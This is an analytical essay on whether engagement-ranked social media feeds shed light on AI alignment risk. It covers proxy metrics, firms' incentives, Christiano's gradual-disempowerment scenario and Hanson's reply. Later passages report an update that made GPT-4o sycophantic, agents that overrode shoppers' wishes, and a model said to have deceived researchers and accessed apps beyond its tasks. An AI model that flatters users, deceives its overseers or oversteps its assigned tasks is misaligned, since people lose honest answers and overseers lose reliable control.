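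Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model and concluded that people would use these apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day if they had no self-control problems. The estimated reduction varied widely, from under 10 minutes for 22% of participants to over 100 minutes for 13%. The researchers walked participants through setting their limits, and they think that offering the feature alone would have had less effect.

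Losing close to a third of the time people spend would hurt any company that sells advertising. But the experiment didn't vary the ranking or the business model, so it can't show how much of the 48 minutes a different feed would have saved. Participants also reported trouble with saving money, exercise and diet, none of which involve engagement ranking. A subscription feed would still tempt people, but its owner would have less reason to make the temptation stronger and less to lose by offering a lock.

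People can overuse a product and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, and cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. Such estimates usually come from asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up a platform. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, argue that this is the wrong question because it assumes that everyone else stays on the platform.

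They asked more than 1,000 American college students three versions of the question, each covering four weeks without the app. There was a real chance that the money would be paid.

| What would happen | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student stops | Would need to be paid $55 | Would need to be paid $47 |
| The student stops, and others are asked to | Would need to be paid $39 | Would need to be paid $37 |
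| All participants on campus stop | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

By the usual measure, then, TikTok was worth $55 to a student, but the same student would have paid $24 to have it taken away from everyone, themselves included. Among users who wanted the app gone but kept using it, the most common reason was fear of missing out. Students who didn't use the apps would have paid even more to shut them down. For comparison, only 5% of participants wanted to live in a world without Maps, which is not a social app.

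The share of users who feel this way is uncertain. By the money measure, 60% of TikTok users would have been better off if the whole campus stopped using it, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. College students are also unusually exposed to what their friends are doing.

Replacing advertising with subscriptions wouldn't free students who stay on a platform because other students do. A student who would have to be paid $55 to leave without the others might well pay a fee to stay, and the company could point to the fee as proof that the student was satisfied. A better ranker wouldn't necessarily help either, since the other students would still be there. Donaldson (2026) concludes in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* that platforms can keep people without addicting them. The self-control experiment suggests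 that many users have both problems.

### When engagement costs the company users

Ranking by engagement alone sometimes hurts the company as well as its users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that engagement ranking keeps people coming back much better than chronological order does. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, the time those users spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. So the companies were broadly right to rank. But the paper also reports that many of the industry experts who contributed to it believed that adding measures of quality, such as whether a post is clickbait, often increases long-term retention further, even where it reduces engagement at first.

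Facebook tested this by giving a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms. The biggest effects came from switching off the terms that demoted clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

Notifications followed the same pattern. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Facebook test in which some users received only the notifications most relevant to them. These users spent less time on Facebook than the control group at first, but more after a year. In another test, Microsoft's search engine Bing deliberately gave people worse results. They had to type more queries to finish the same task, which looks like engagement, but they gradually came back less often.

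Meta (2025) has since reported that a new system for Instagram sends far fewer notifications and gets a higher click-through rate. This is weaker evidence, because the click-through rate is clicks divided by notifications sent. It rises whenever a company stops sending notifications that people ignore, whether or not anyone uses the app more.

These cases make good stories, and Sigerson and colleagues warn that the published record probably exaggerates how common they are. Their paper draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that a change that helps in the short run usually helps in the long run too. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Reversals are concentrated in a few areas, including content quality.

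Even so, two months is short compared with the year or two that the Facebook tests needed. Companies also tend to stop a test early when the first results are clearly bad, so they would rarely see a change hurt engagement badly for three months and then more than make up for it.

### Why a firm would harm itself

When a company drives away its own users for a few weeks of extra clicks, the explanation has to lie in how it makes decisions, not in greed. All the workshop participants said their companies care most about long-term results, yet they cite a survey of 13 organisations which found that most tests last two weeks or less.

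Suppose a change makes the app slightly harder to put down, so that people who open it spend 0.5% longer there from the first day. It also annoys them, and in the end 1% of daily users stop coming. On social media, Sigerson and colleagues say, about half of a ranking change's eventual effect on daily users appears within roughly a month. If half of what remains appears in each later month, the results look like this (the two percentages are invented):

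| Time since the change | Time per daily user | Number of daily users | Total time on the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | +0.5% | −0.15% | +0.35% |
| 2 weeks | +0.5% | −0.28% | +0.22% |
| 1 month | +0.5% | −0.50% | 0 |
| 6 months | +0.5% | −0.98% | −0.49% |

If a team decides after two weeks, it launches the change and reports a gain. The loss appears months later, mixed in with the effects of everything else the company has launched since, and by then the manager responsible may have changed jobs. Large platforms run more than 10,000 tests a year, so small mistakes like this could add up.

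This is an agency failure inside the firm. Executives who want a lasting business judge their managers by numbers available before the next review. The managers know more than anyone above them about what they have changed, and they gain from changes that look good early. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this is a failure of direct alignment, even if the software worked perfectly.

The usual remedy is to predict long-term results from short-term ones, which brings back the problem of proxies. One participant described how a team might notice that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and then send everybody a notification every seventh day. Activity after 7 days would rise but no longer predict activity after 60. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a long experiment, but long experiments are expensive and keep some users on a version that the company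 believes is worse.

Executives share responsibility for this with their managers, because executives choose the targets and could pay for longer tests. Facebook paid for one that ran for two years. If a company has results like those and still rewards teams for two-week gains, its executives have either accepted the loss or failed to manage it.

Longer tests would also fix only part of the harm. They would detect clickbait and pointless notifications, which eventually drive people away, but would miss harm from a feed that people keep using because their friends do, and harm to people who never open the app.

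### Feeds with no revenue at stake

The most direct test of the profit motive is to remove it and keep the metric. William Brady and colleagues did this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. They recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans and gave each person one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The first imitated X and Meta by ranking posts by predicted engagement, and the second was chronological. The third reduced the influence of the most prolific accounts, demoted posts likely to be toxic and promoted posts likely to start a constructive conversation.

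Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. The researchers had no advertisers and nothing to gain from users' time, so ranking by engagement is enough to produce an angrier feed.

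This counts against the view that the harm was never an engineering issue. It doesn't clear the companies, because Brady's team chose engagement to study it, and an operator with no revenue at stake might have chosen something else. The third feed shows that an alternative existed. It reduced toxic content, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Its rule about prolific accounts is close to Sparing Sharing, the proposal Zuckerberg weakened by 80%. Bluesky's users lean left and the trial lasted only two months, so the same feed might do worse elsewhere.

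An engagement metric can therefore do the damage without a profit motive, though profit helps explain why companies kept the metric after they had reason to doubt it. Neither explains all of the hostility. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which describes a large experiment in India, found that the intervention reduced the sharing of toxic posts mainly because people viewed fewer posts overall, and to a lesser extent because they became less likely to share the toxic posts they saw. The paper's explanation is that users seek out the content they like.

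Independent operators can also reproduce other faults of the big platforms, such as favouring people whose posts have already been shown. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) searched 250 custom feeds on Bluesky for cases in which different people had posted identical text. In a third of these cases, a feed showed one copy and left out another. Authors whom a feed had never shown before ranked lower with the same text, by a little more than the difference between fourth place and fifth.

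A company that charges users instead of advertisers still has reason to rank posts by viewing time. It wants people to renew, but they may decide only once a month, and a two-week test won't capture many of those decisions. It therefore needs a proxy, and viewing time is the obvious one. Letting users choose between paying and seeing advertisements may not help much either. In the simulations that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues based on their advertising experiment, about 17% of users paid for a version of Facebook without advertisements, and the overall results for users and the company hardly changed. A company funded by fees might eventually choose better posts, but the simulations don't allow for that.

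A company can even increase engagement while trying to reduce it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes an experiment in which a large short-video platform tried to get people to sleep by promoting, between 1 and 5 a.m., clips of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75%. Many users liked celebrity videos more than the recommender had predicted, and it adjusted their feeds to match. The platform wanted people to watch less during those hours, but it had not changed the recommender's objective.

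### Meta's settlement and its rivals

The settlement that ended the states' trial in Oakland changed Meta's incentives from outside the company. On 26 August 2026 Meta agreed to pay more than 50 state and territorial attorneys general up to $17.1 billion over ten years, without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta also agreed to check users' ages, hide like counts from teenagers by default and offer them a chronological feed that isn't personalised. The agreement still needed court approval when the California Attorney General announced it.

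About $5 billion of the money, and the strictest limits, depend on what other companies do. TikTok, YouTube and Snap would have to come under "substantively equivalent obligations", and the larger companies would also have to make comparable payments. The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) sets out the two stages:

| | Meta alone | If the rivals are bound too |
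|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit for teenagers | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour on each app |
| Overnight block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Meta's payments | About $12 billion | About $17 billion |

The guaranteed sum is approximate because the states' own announcements disagree. Fortune (2026) found figures of $12.1 billion, $12.19 billion and $12.7 billion.

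One explanation for the condition is that Meta feared losing teenagers' time to its competitors. A teenager locked out of Instagram at ten can open TikTok, just as the people in the toxicity experiment moved to other sites. Meta (2026) said the protections would "only be truly effective" if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, similarly called the harm "an industry-wide problem" (quoted in OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'*, 2026). A limit on every app would also remove much of the incentive to compete on addictiveness, which Ichihashi and Kim model, because once a teenager has used up the hour, a more addictive app can't get any more of their time.

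But Meta accepted the two-hour limit and the midnight block without waiting for other companies to do the same. Competition may have kept it from accepting stricter limits, but didn't stop it from accepting these once it faced a trial.

The rival reading is that the condition serves Meta. Rossini (2026), in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, calls the deal an attempt to constrain TikTok and YouTube. Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, write that it could push rivals into the same rules while leaving Meta's core recommendation business largely intact. The terms partly support this reading. The states get another $5 billion if they succeed against Meta's competitors, which gives them a strong reason to pursue those companies. And because Meta owns two of the apps, a one-hour limit on each would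 still leave it with up to two hours of a teenager's day, compared with one for TikTok. This advantage is smaller if few teenagers want to spend an hour on Facebook.

Settling had other benefits for Meta. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that the deal will cost the company about three months' profit and spared Zuckerberg cross-examination. None of this shows that Meta's worry about competition was insincere, because a company would ask for the same clause whether it feared losing users to its rivals or hoped to hold them back.

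The agreement limits how long teenagers can look at the feed much more than it changes how Meta ranks it. The chronological option covers only the home feed, and teenagers have to choose it, which few are likely to do. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when hiding them was the default.

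Users who choose chronological order may not get a better feed, because it also removes the quality signals that companies have added to their rankers. In the 2020 experiments, it increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that she would have preferred to let users build their own recommendations from topics and people they pick. Meta can keep ranking the feed much as before for teenagers who leave the default alone, until their two hours run out.

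## What the feed case still shows about AI risk

People who worry about AI cite feeds because they expect the case to tell them something about more capable systems. It could bear on at least three general hypotheses:

- D: It is hard to make an AI system pursue its operator's goal.
- P: Measurable proxies part from people's welfare when a system optimises them strongly.
- G: Firms and markets leave profitable AI harms uncorrected.

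All three can be true at once, but they call for different remedies. If D is true, companies need better technical methods before they can trust their systems. If G is true, a company with perfect control of its AI would still do harm, and better methods might help it do more. P causes trouble in either case, because a well-meaning company can optimize for the wrong metric, and an indifferent one can cite a favorable metric as proof that its users are happy.

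Russell's argument from feeds relies mainly on P. Those who add that nobody wanted the results also rely on D, and the support for D depends heavily on what the operators wanted.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Evidence supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. For someone who starts out thinking a hypothesis is as likely as not, a prior of 0.5, the calculation is:

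New probability = chance of the evidence if true ÷ (chance if true + chance if false)

Suppose the operators wanted engagement, whatever it did to people. If AI systems are easy to direct, their rankers deliver that engagement and the harm that comes with it. If AI systems are hard to direct (D), the rankers may also do damage that even the operators dislike. A harmful feed is therefore about as likely either way. If its probability is, say, 0.60 when D is true and 0.55 when D is false, observing one raises the probability of D only from 0.50 to 0.52.

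Now suppose the operators wanted satisfied users and mistook engagement for satisfaction. A harmful feed then means they didn't get what they wanted, which is more likely if D is true. If the probability of that outcome is 0.60 when D is true and 0.30 when D is false, the probability of D rises to 0.67.

The evidence bearing on G is that a harmful feed stayed in place for years. If the operators wanted engagement, the feed's survival is much more likely in a world where firms and markets leave profitable harms alone (0.70) than in one where they usually correct them (0.20), so the probability of G rises to 0.78. If the operators hadn't noticed the harm, the feed's survival is only weak evidence of whether they would have corrected it.

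| Hypothesis | Operators wanted engagement: chance if true / if false | New probability | Engagement misled operators: chance if true / if false | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.30 | 0.67 |
| P | 0.75 / 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.25 | 0.72 |
| G | 0.70 / 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.56 |

P gains support in both cases because P is about the gap between what a system measures and what is good for people, and that gap exists whether or not the operator minds it.

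Someone who thinks the two readings are equally likely would put D at about 0.59. The readings need not be exclusive, since one company can fit both at different times. Facebook's 2018 change mostly fits the second reading, and its refusal two years later to give up interactions fits the first.

### Which inputs matter

Only the ratios between the chances matter, so 0.06 and 0.055 would also have taken D to 0.52. D depends most on the 0.30, the chance that a company that wants satisfied users gets a harmful feed even though AI is easy to direct. Under the second reading, changing that chance to 0.15 would put D at 0.80, and changing it to 0.50 would put D at 0.55.

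There is a good case for a figure above 0.30. Managers who rely on short tests or hasty surveys can ruin a feed with software that does exactly what they ask. The company then doesn't get what it wanted, but this has more to do with management than with AI.

The balance between the readings matters less. Someone who is 80% sure that the operators wanted engagement gets 0.55 for D instead of 0.59. Prior beliefs matter much more. If the readings are equally likely, a sceptic who starts at 0.20 ends at 0.27 and a believer who starts at 0.80 ends at 0.85, so the feed case shouldn't narrow their disagreement much.

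G depends mostly on the 0.20. Companies sometimes leave harms alone for reasons other than profit. Facebook, for example, kept a harmful weight on angry reactions partly because it wanted to seem neutral. If such reasons are common, known harms would often persist even where markets punish profitable ones. Raising the 0.20 to 0.40 lowers G from 0.78 to 0.64.

The calculation also treats feeds as a randomly chosen example. Safety writers discuss feeds partly because feeds went wrong, and they say much less about spam filters or route planners. Suppose twenty kinds of AI system are in wide use, and each has a 20% chance of doing serious harm if some hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. For a system chosen in advance, harm would have a likelihood ratio of 2. But the chance that at least one of the twenty does harm is 99% if the hypothesis is true and 88% if it is false, a ratio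 of only 1.1. The discount for feeds should be somewhat smaller, because they were among the first learned systems to reach billions of people, and anyone looking for early signs of trouble would have checked them anyway.

The word "strongly" is a weakness in P, because Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with chronological order, not a weak optimiser with a strong one. The claim that the gap widens as optimisation gets stronger still rests mostly on theory, such as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

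### You get what you measure

If P and G are both true, things could go badly wrong even though many operators get roughly the systems they asked for. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how in *What failure looks like* (2019). Under the heading "You get what you measure", he tells a slower story than the popular one of a malicious machine that suddenly seizes power.

Christiano argues that someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote can't rely on trial and error, because they can't quickly measure whether they have succeeded. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction with life and helping them live well. Institutions already find it easier to pursue goals they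 can measure, and machine learning widens the gap by letting them search through vast numbers of strategies.

For a while, people cope by improving the proxies when they notice failures and banning the worst abuses, and most people get richer. As the systems become more complicated, the repairs become too hard for people to work out, so they hand them over to machines that also pursue measurable goals. Companies end up profiting by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces keep complaints down by suppressing them. Millions of systems optimising for simple goals then resist large-scale attempts at reform. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar drift.

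Feeds fit the early part of this story well. Platforms chose a measurable goal, ran thousands of tests a year to advance it, and then patched the results with surveys, demotions and new weights. Feeds have not matched the later part so far. X cut ragebait sharply by changing how it weighted replies, and people could still understand what had gone wrong.

This scenario is still possible even if the companies wanted engagement. Christiano presents it as what happens if researchers fail at intent alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its operator wants, so he has something like D in mind. But his prediction about companies could come true without that failure if a company wants profit for its own sake. Other parts of the story do need D, such as the investors who want to use their profits to improve the world and end up surrounded by advisers who merely convince them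 that they have.

One reason for doubt is that people often notice when an optimiser gives a silly answer. The mathematician George Dantzig, who invented a widely used optimisation method in the late 1940s, once applied it to his own diet and told his wife to serve whatever the computer chose. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

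Dantzig could see what was wrong with the diet before he ate anything. A feed's choices take effect at once, and its faults are often harder to spot. Companies have a commercial reason to fix faults that customers notice, such as clickbait, but much less reason to fix those that customers never trace to the feed. After years of such fixes, most of the remaining faults could be hidden. This is a reason to expect Dantzig's kind of correction to work less well for feeds, though nobody knows how many hidden faults there are.

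Carl Shulman raised another doubt in the comments under *What failure looks like*. He considered a half-aligned world unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align their systems further and "largely reverse things like Facebook click-maximization manipulation". That may happen if the people in charge of the AI want it to, but a platform that wanted engagement could use the same AI to get more of it. Shulman's remedy works better when users or regulators control the AI, because they could use it to filter feeds or find the harm.

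In the same exchange, Christiano was less gloomy than the post might suggest. His median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he thought they would most likely still prevent the obvious disasters. They could, for instance, train systems to take only actions whose predicted results look acceptable to people on video. The danger is that the videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong. He also conceded that the slow part of his story could seem brief to an onlooker if AI progress was fast enough. Other systems might not get the years of public argument and several rounds of repair that feeds have had.

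### Hanson's objection

Christiano wrote that the early stages of his scenario would look much like corporate lobbying, or like principal-agent problems in human institutions. The economist Robin Hanson thought this resemblance was a reason to worry less. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he argues that Christiano's fear doesn't fit what economists have learned about principal-agent problems.

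An agent can earn what economists call an agency rent, an extra gain that comes from knowing and doing things the principal can't see. The principal may also get less of what they wanted. Hanson finds it plausible that both losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity. Suppose an agent's work is worth 100, and the principal loses 10 of it and keeps 90. If a much more capable agent produces 1,000, a proportional loss is 100 and the principal keeps 900. The principal would end up worse off than before only if the loss rose from 10% to more than 91%. Hanson says he knows of nothing in the academic literature that predicts a rise like this.

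Hanson also says economists have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest losses. He imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs someone to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He suspects that the child does better as the candidates get more capable. He allows that AI may be different, but thinks the people who say so have to show why.

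Christiano has since answered that his scenario doesn't require unusually large rents, because AI systems could earn ordinary rents while making people richer. The harm would come later, if the systems used their accumulated wealth and influence against people's interests. Principal-agent models measure what the principal loses while the agent does the job, so they leave out the harm done by an employee who takes an ordinary wage, buys a gun with it and later shoots the employer.

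Nearly all of the models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, whereas many stories about AI accidents depend on an action that nobody thought of. In one of Russell's examples, people ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic, and it does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. The economist Daniel Garrett, asked about a case of this kind, said that it would be easy to write down a model in which the principal overlooks an action, and that economists may have paid this little attention because the conclusion follows so directly. He didn't think the literature ruled out such perverse outcomes. But because a model like that assumes the principal has missed something, we can't use it to estimate how often principals will miss things.

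Economists have also rarely studied a principal who is less capable than the agent. An extensive search, which included asking several specialists in contract theory, found only two papers. Another economist, Takuro Yamashita, said that such models were possible and that most researchers had been asking other questions. This lack of research partly explains why, as Hanson points out, economists haven't found smarter agents to be more dangerous.

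Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, objects that the literature takes enforceable contracts for granted, and that institutions such as the courts may be too weak to hold a very advanced AI to one. This objection is fair for systems that could overpower a government, but weaker for less capable ones, because people who found they couldn't enforce their agreements with an AI would have good reason to stop using it.

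Where the theory does apply, its implications for AI are mixed. Rents tend to be larger when a task is complex and hard to monitor, and AI will take on many such tasks. But rents tend to be smaller when many similar agents compete for the work, and a company can copy an AI system far more cheaply than it can train another employee. The results also depend heavily on a model's assumptions, so a finding about sales staff may not apply to software. Hanson is right that the literature contains no prediction of catastrophe, but this is weak evidence that catastrophe won't happen, since economists built most of the models for situations where it couldn't.

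Hanson's advice to wait for more detail has held up less well. He doubted that anyone could usefully work on the problem long before powerful AI existed, but by 2023 Phelps and Ranson had provided a counterexample. They gave AI agents a simple online shopping task and found that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode the wishes of the person they were shopping for. GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training, so some of the conflict may have been between the user and the developer, much as a feed can serve its operator but fail its user.

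### Is an ordinary agency problem a small one?

People have dealt with agency problems such as idle employees and self-serving executives for centuries, and most businesses survive them. Principals keep these problems small by checking results, dismissing agents who let them down, choosing among rivals and suing for breach of contract. Calling feeds an ordinary agency problem is reassuring only if such methods work there too.

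Feed users have little of this, since they can't check the ranker's work and would leave their friends behind if they switched apps. People who never open the app have even less, because they have no agent to dismiss.

Calling a risk an "agency problem" doesn't mean the damage will be limited, even with better checks. Bodyguards have killed the rulers they were hired to protect. Hanson's proportional losses are a reasonable guess for agents who shirk or overcharge, but a poor one for agents who can do something drastic that the principal hasn't foreseen or can't prevent.

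The reassurance is better supported for the relationship between operators and their rankers. When Facebook's engineers set the weight on angry reactions to zero, the feed changed as they intended. Some fixes failed for technical reasons, but no ranker hid what it was doing or resisted a change. This counts a little against D, but it is weak evidence about more capable systems, because a program that scores one post at a time cannot deceive its engineers, whatever its objective.

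The public can therefore have a large agency problem with a company even when the company has only a small one with its software. G lies in the public's problem with the company, so the small size of the software problem is no reason for comfort.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, once called algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs". In April 2025 his company ran into a similar problem. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made the model sycophantic, or inclined to please people at the expense of honesty. When one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential. The update also made the model more likely to validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*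 (2025).

OpenAI traced much of the trouble to how it had rewarded the model. In reinforcement learning, the company scores a model's answers using several reward signals, each with a weight, as predicted reactions have in a feed. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

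For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer has the higher total if approval has less than half the weight of the main signal. If approval has more weight than that, training favours the flattering answer.

Changing a weight in X's feed reorders existing posts, whereas a reward changes the model itself, which then writes new answers in conversations that nobody has scored. Nobody at OpenAI had to write a rule in favour of flattery. This is closer than any feed to Russell's picture of software that finds its own way to influence people, although one researcher had described this particular danger in 2021, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic had a test for it by 2022.

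OpenAI's own tests missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company relied on the evaluations and the A/B test instead.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and decided by Sunday that the model's behaviour wasn't acceptable. It changed the standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about a day. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later promised to block launches over such problems even when the A/B tests looked good.

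On this account, a proxy misled the operator, which supports D and P. The support for D is stronger than in the feed case because OpenAI had put its goal in writing. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. In the feed case, the company's goal has to be inferred from a chief executive's old emails.

Critics saw ordinary product optimisation instead. OpenAI had tested several versions on the public and launched the one that did best, which was a chatbot that told people what they wanted to hear. On this view, the conflict was between safety and the product's success, or between what people say they want from a chatbot and what they reward with a thumbs-up. OpenAI soon made the model less sycophantic.

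*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that by April 2025 the company had come to treat the share of users who returned daily or weekly as an important measure. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH, whose users were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people.

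The two accounts differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If they are right, some staff had identified the problem before the launch, and the failure was as much in how OpenAI made the decision as in what its tests could detect.

The quick withdrawal is some evidence that OpenAI didn't want so much flattery, but by that Sunday the update was a public embarrassment, and keeping it might have hurt the company more than removing it. The choice of replacement is more informative. OpenAI went back to its March version, although Altman had said that the last couple of updates, including that one, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science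 and coding. So OpenAI knowingly accepted some flattery, apparently for the sake of a more capable model and not for engagement.

The possible harm was more serious than bad business advice. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how many crises the chatbot caused, and they didn't all result from one update, which lasted only a few days. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back had been foreseen.

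In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating, and outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold. That October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company watches whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. Her explanation is close to Zuckerberg's defence of time spent.

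A company can meet a target for daily users by making a better product, so setting one isn't the same as ordering staff to bring back flattery. But the target does give the staff who choose between the next set of candidates a reason to prefer another version like HH. The case therefore gives some support to G, but less than Facebook's handling of reshares does, because OpenAI withdrew the worst version and then launched a safer model that some customers liked less.

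Better incentives might not have been enough. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affected the whole industry, and that small improvements were possible but a full fix would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train their models. Even a company with nothing to gain from return visits would have to find out whether its answers were good, and the easiest way to do that is to ask people whether they liked them.

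More direct evidence for D now comes from language models that broke their operators' instructions. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.
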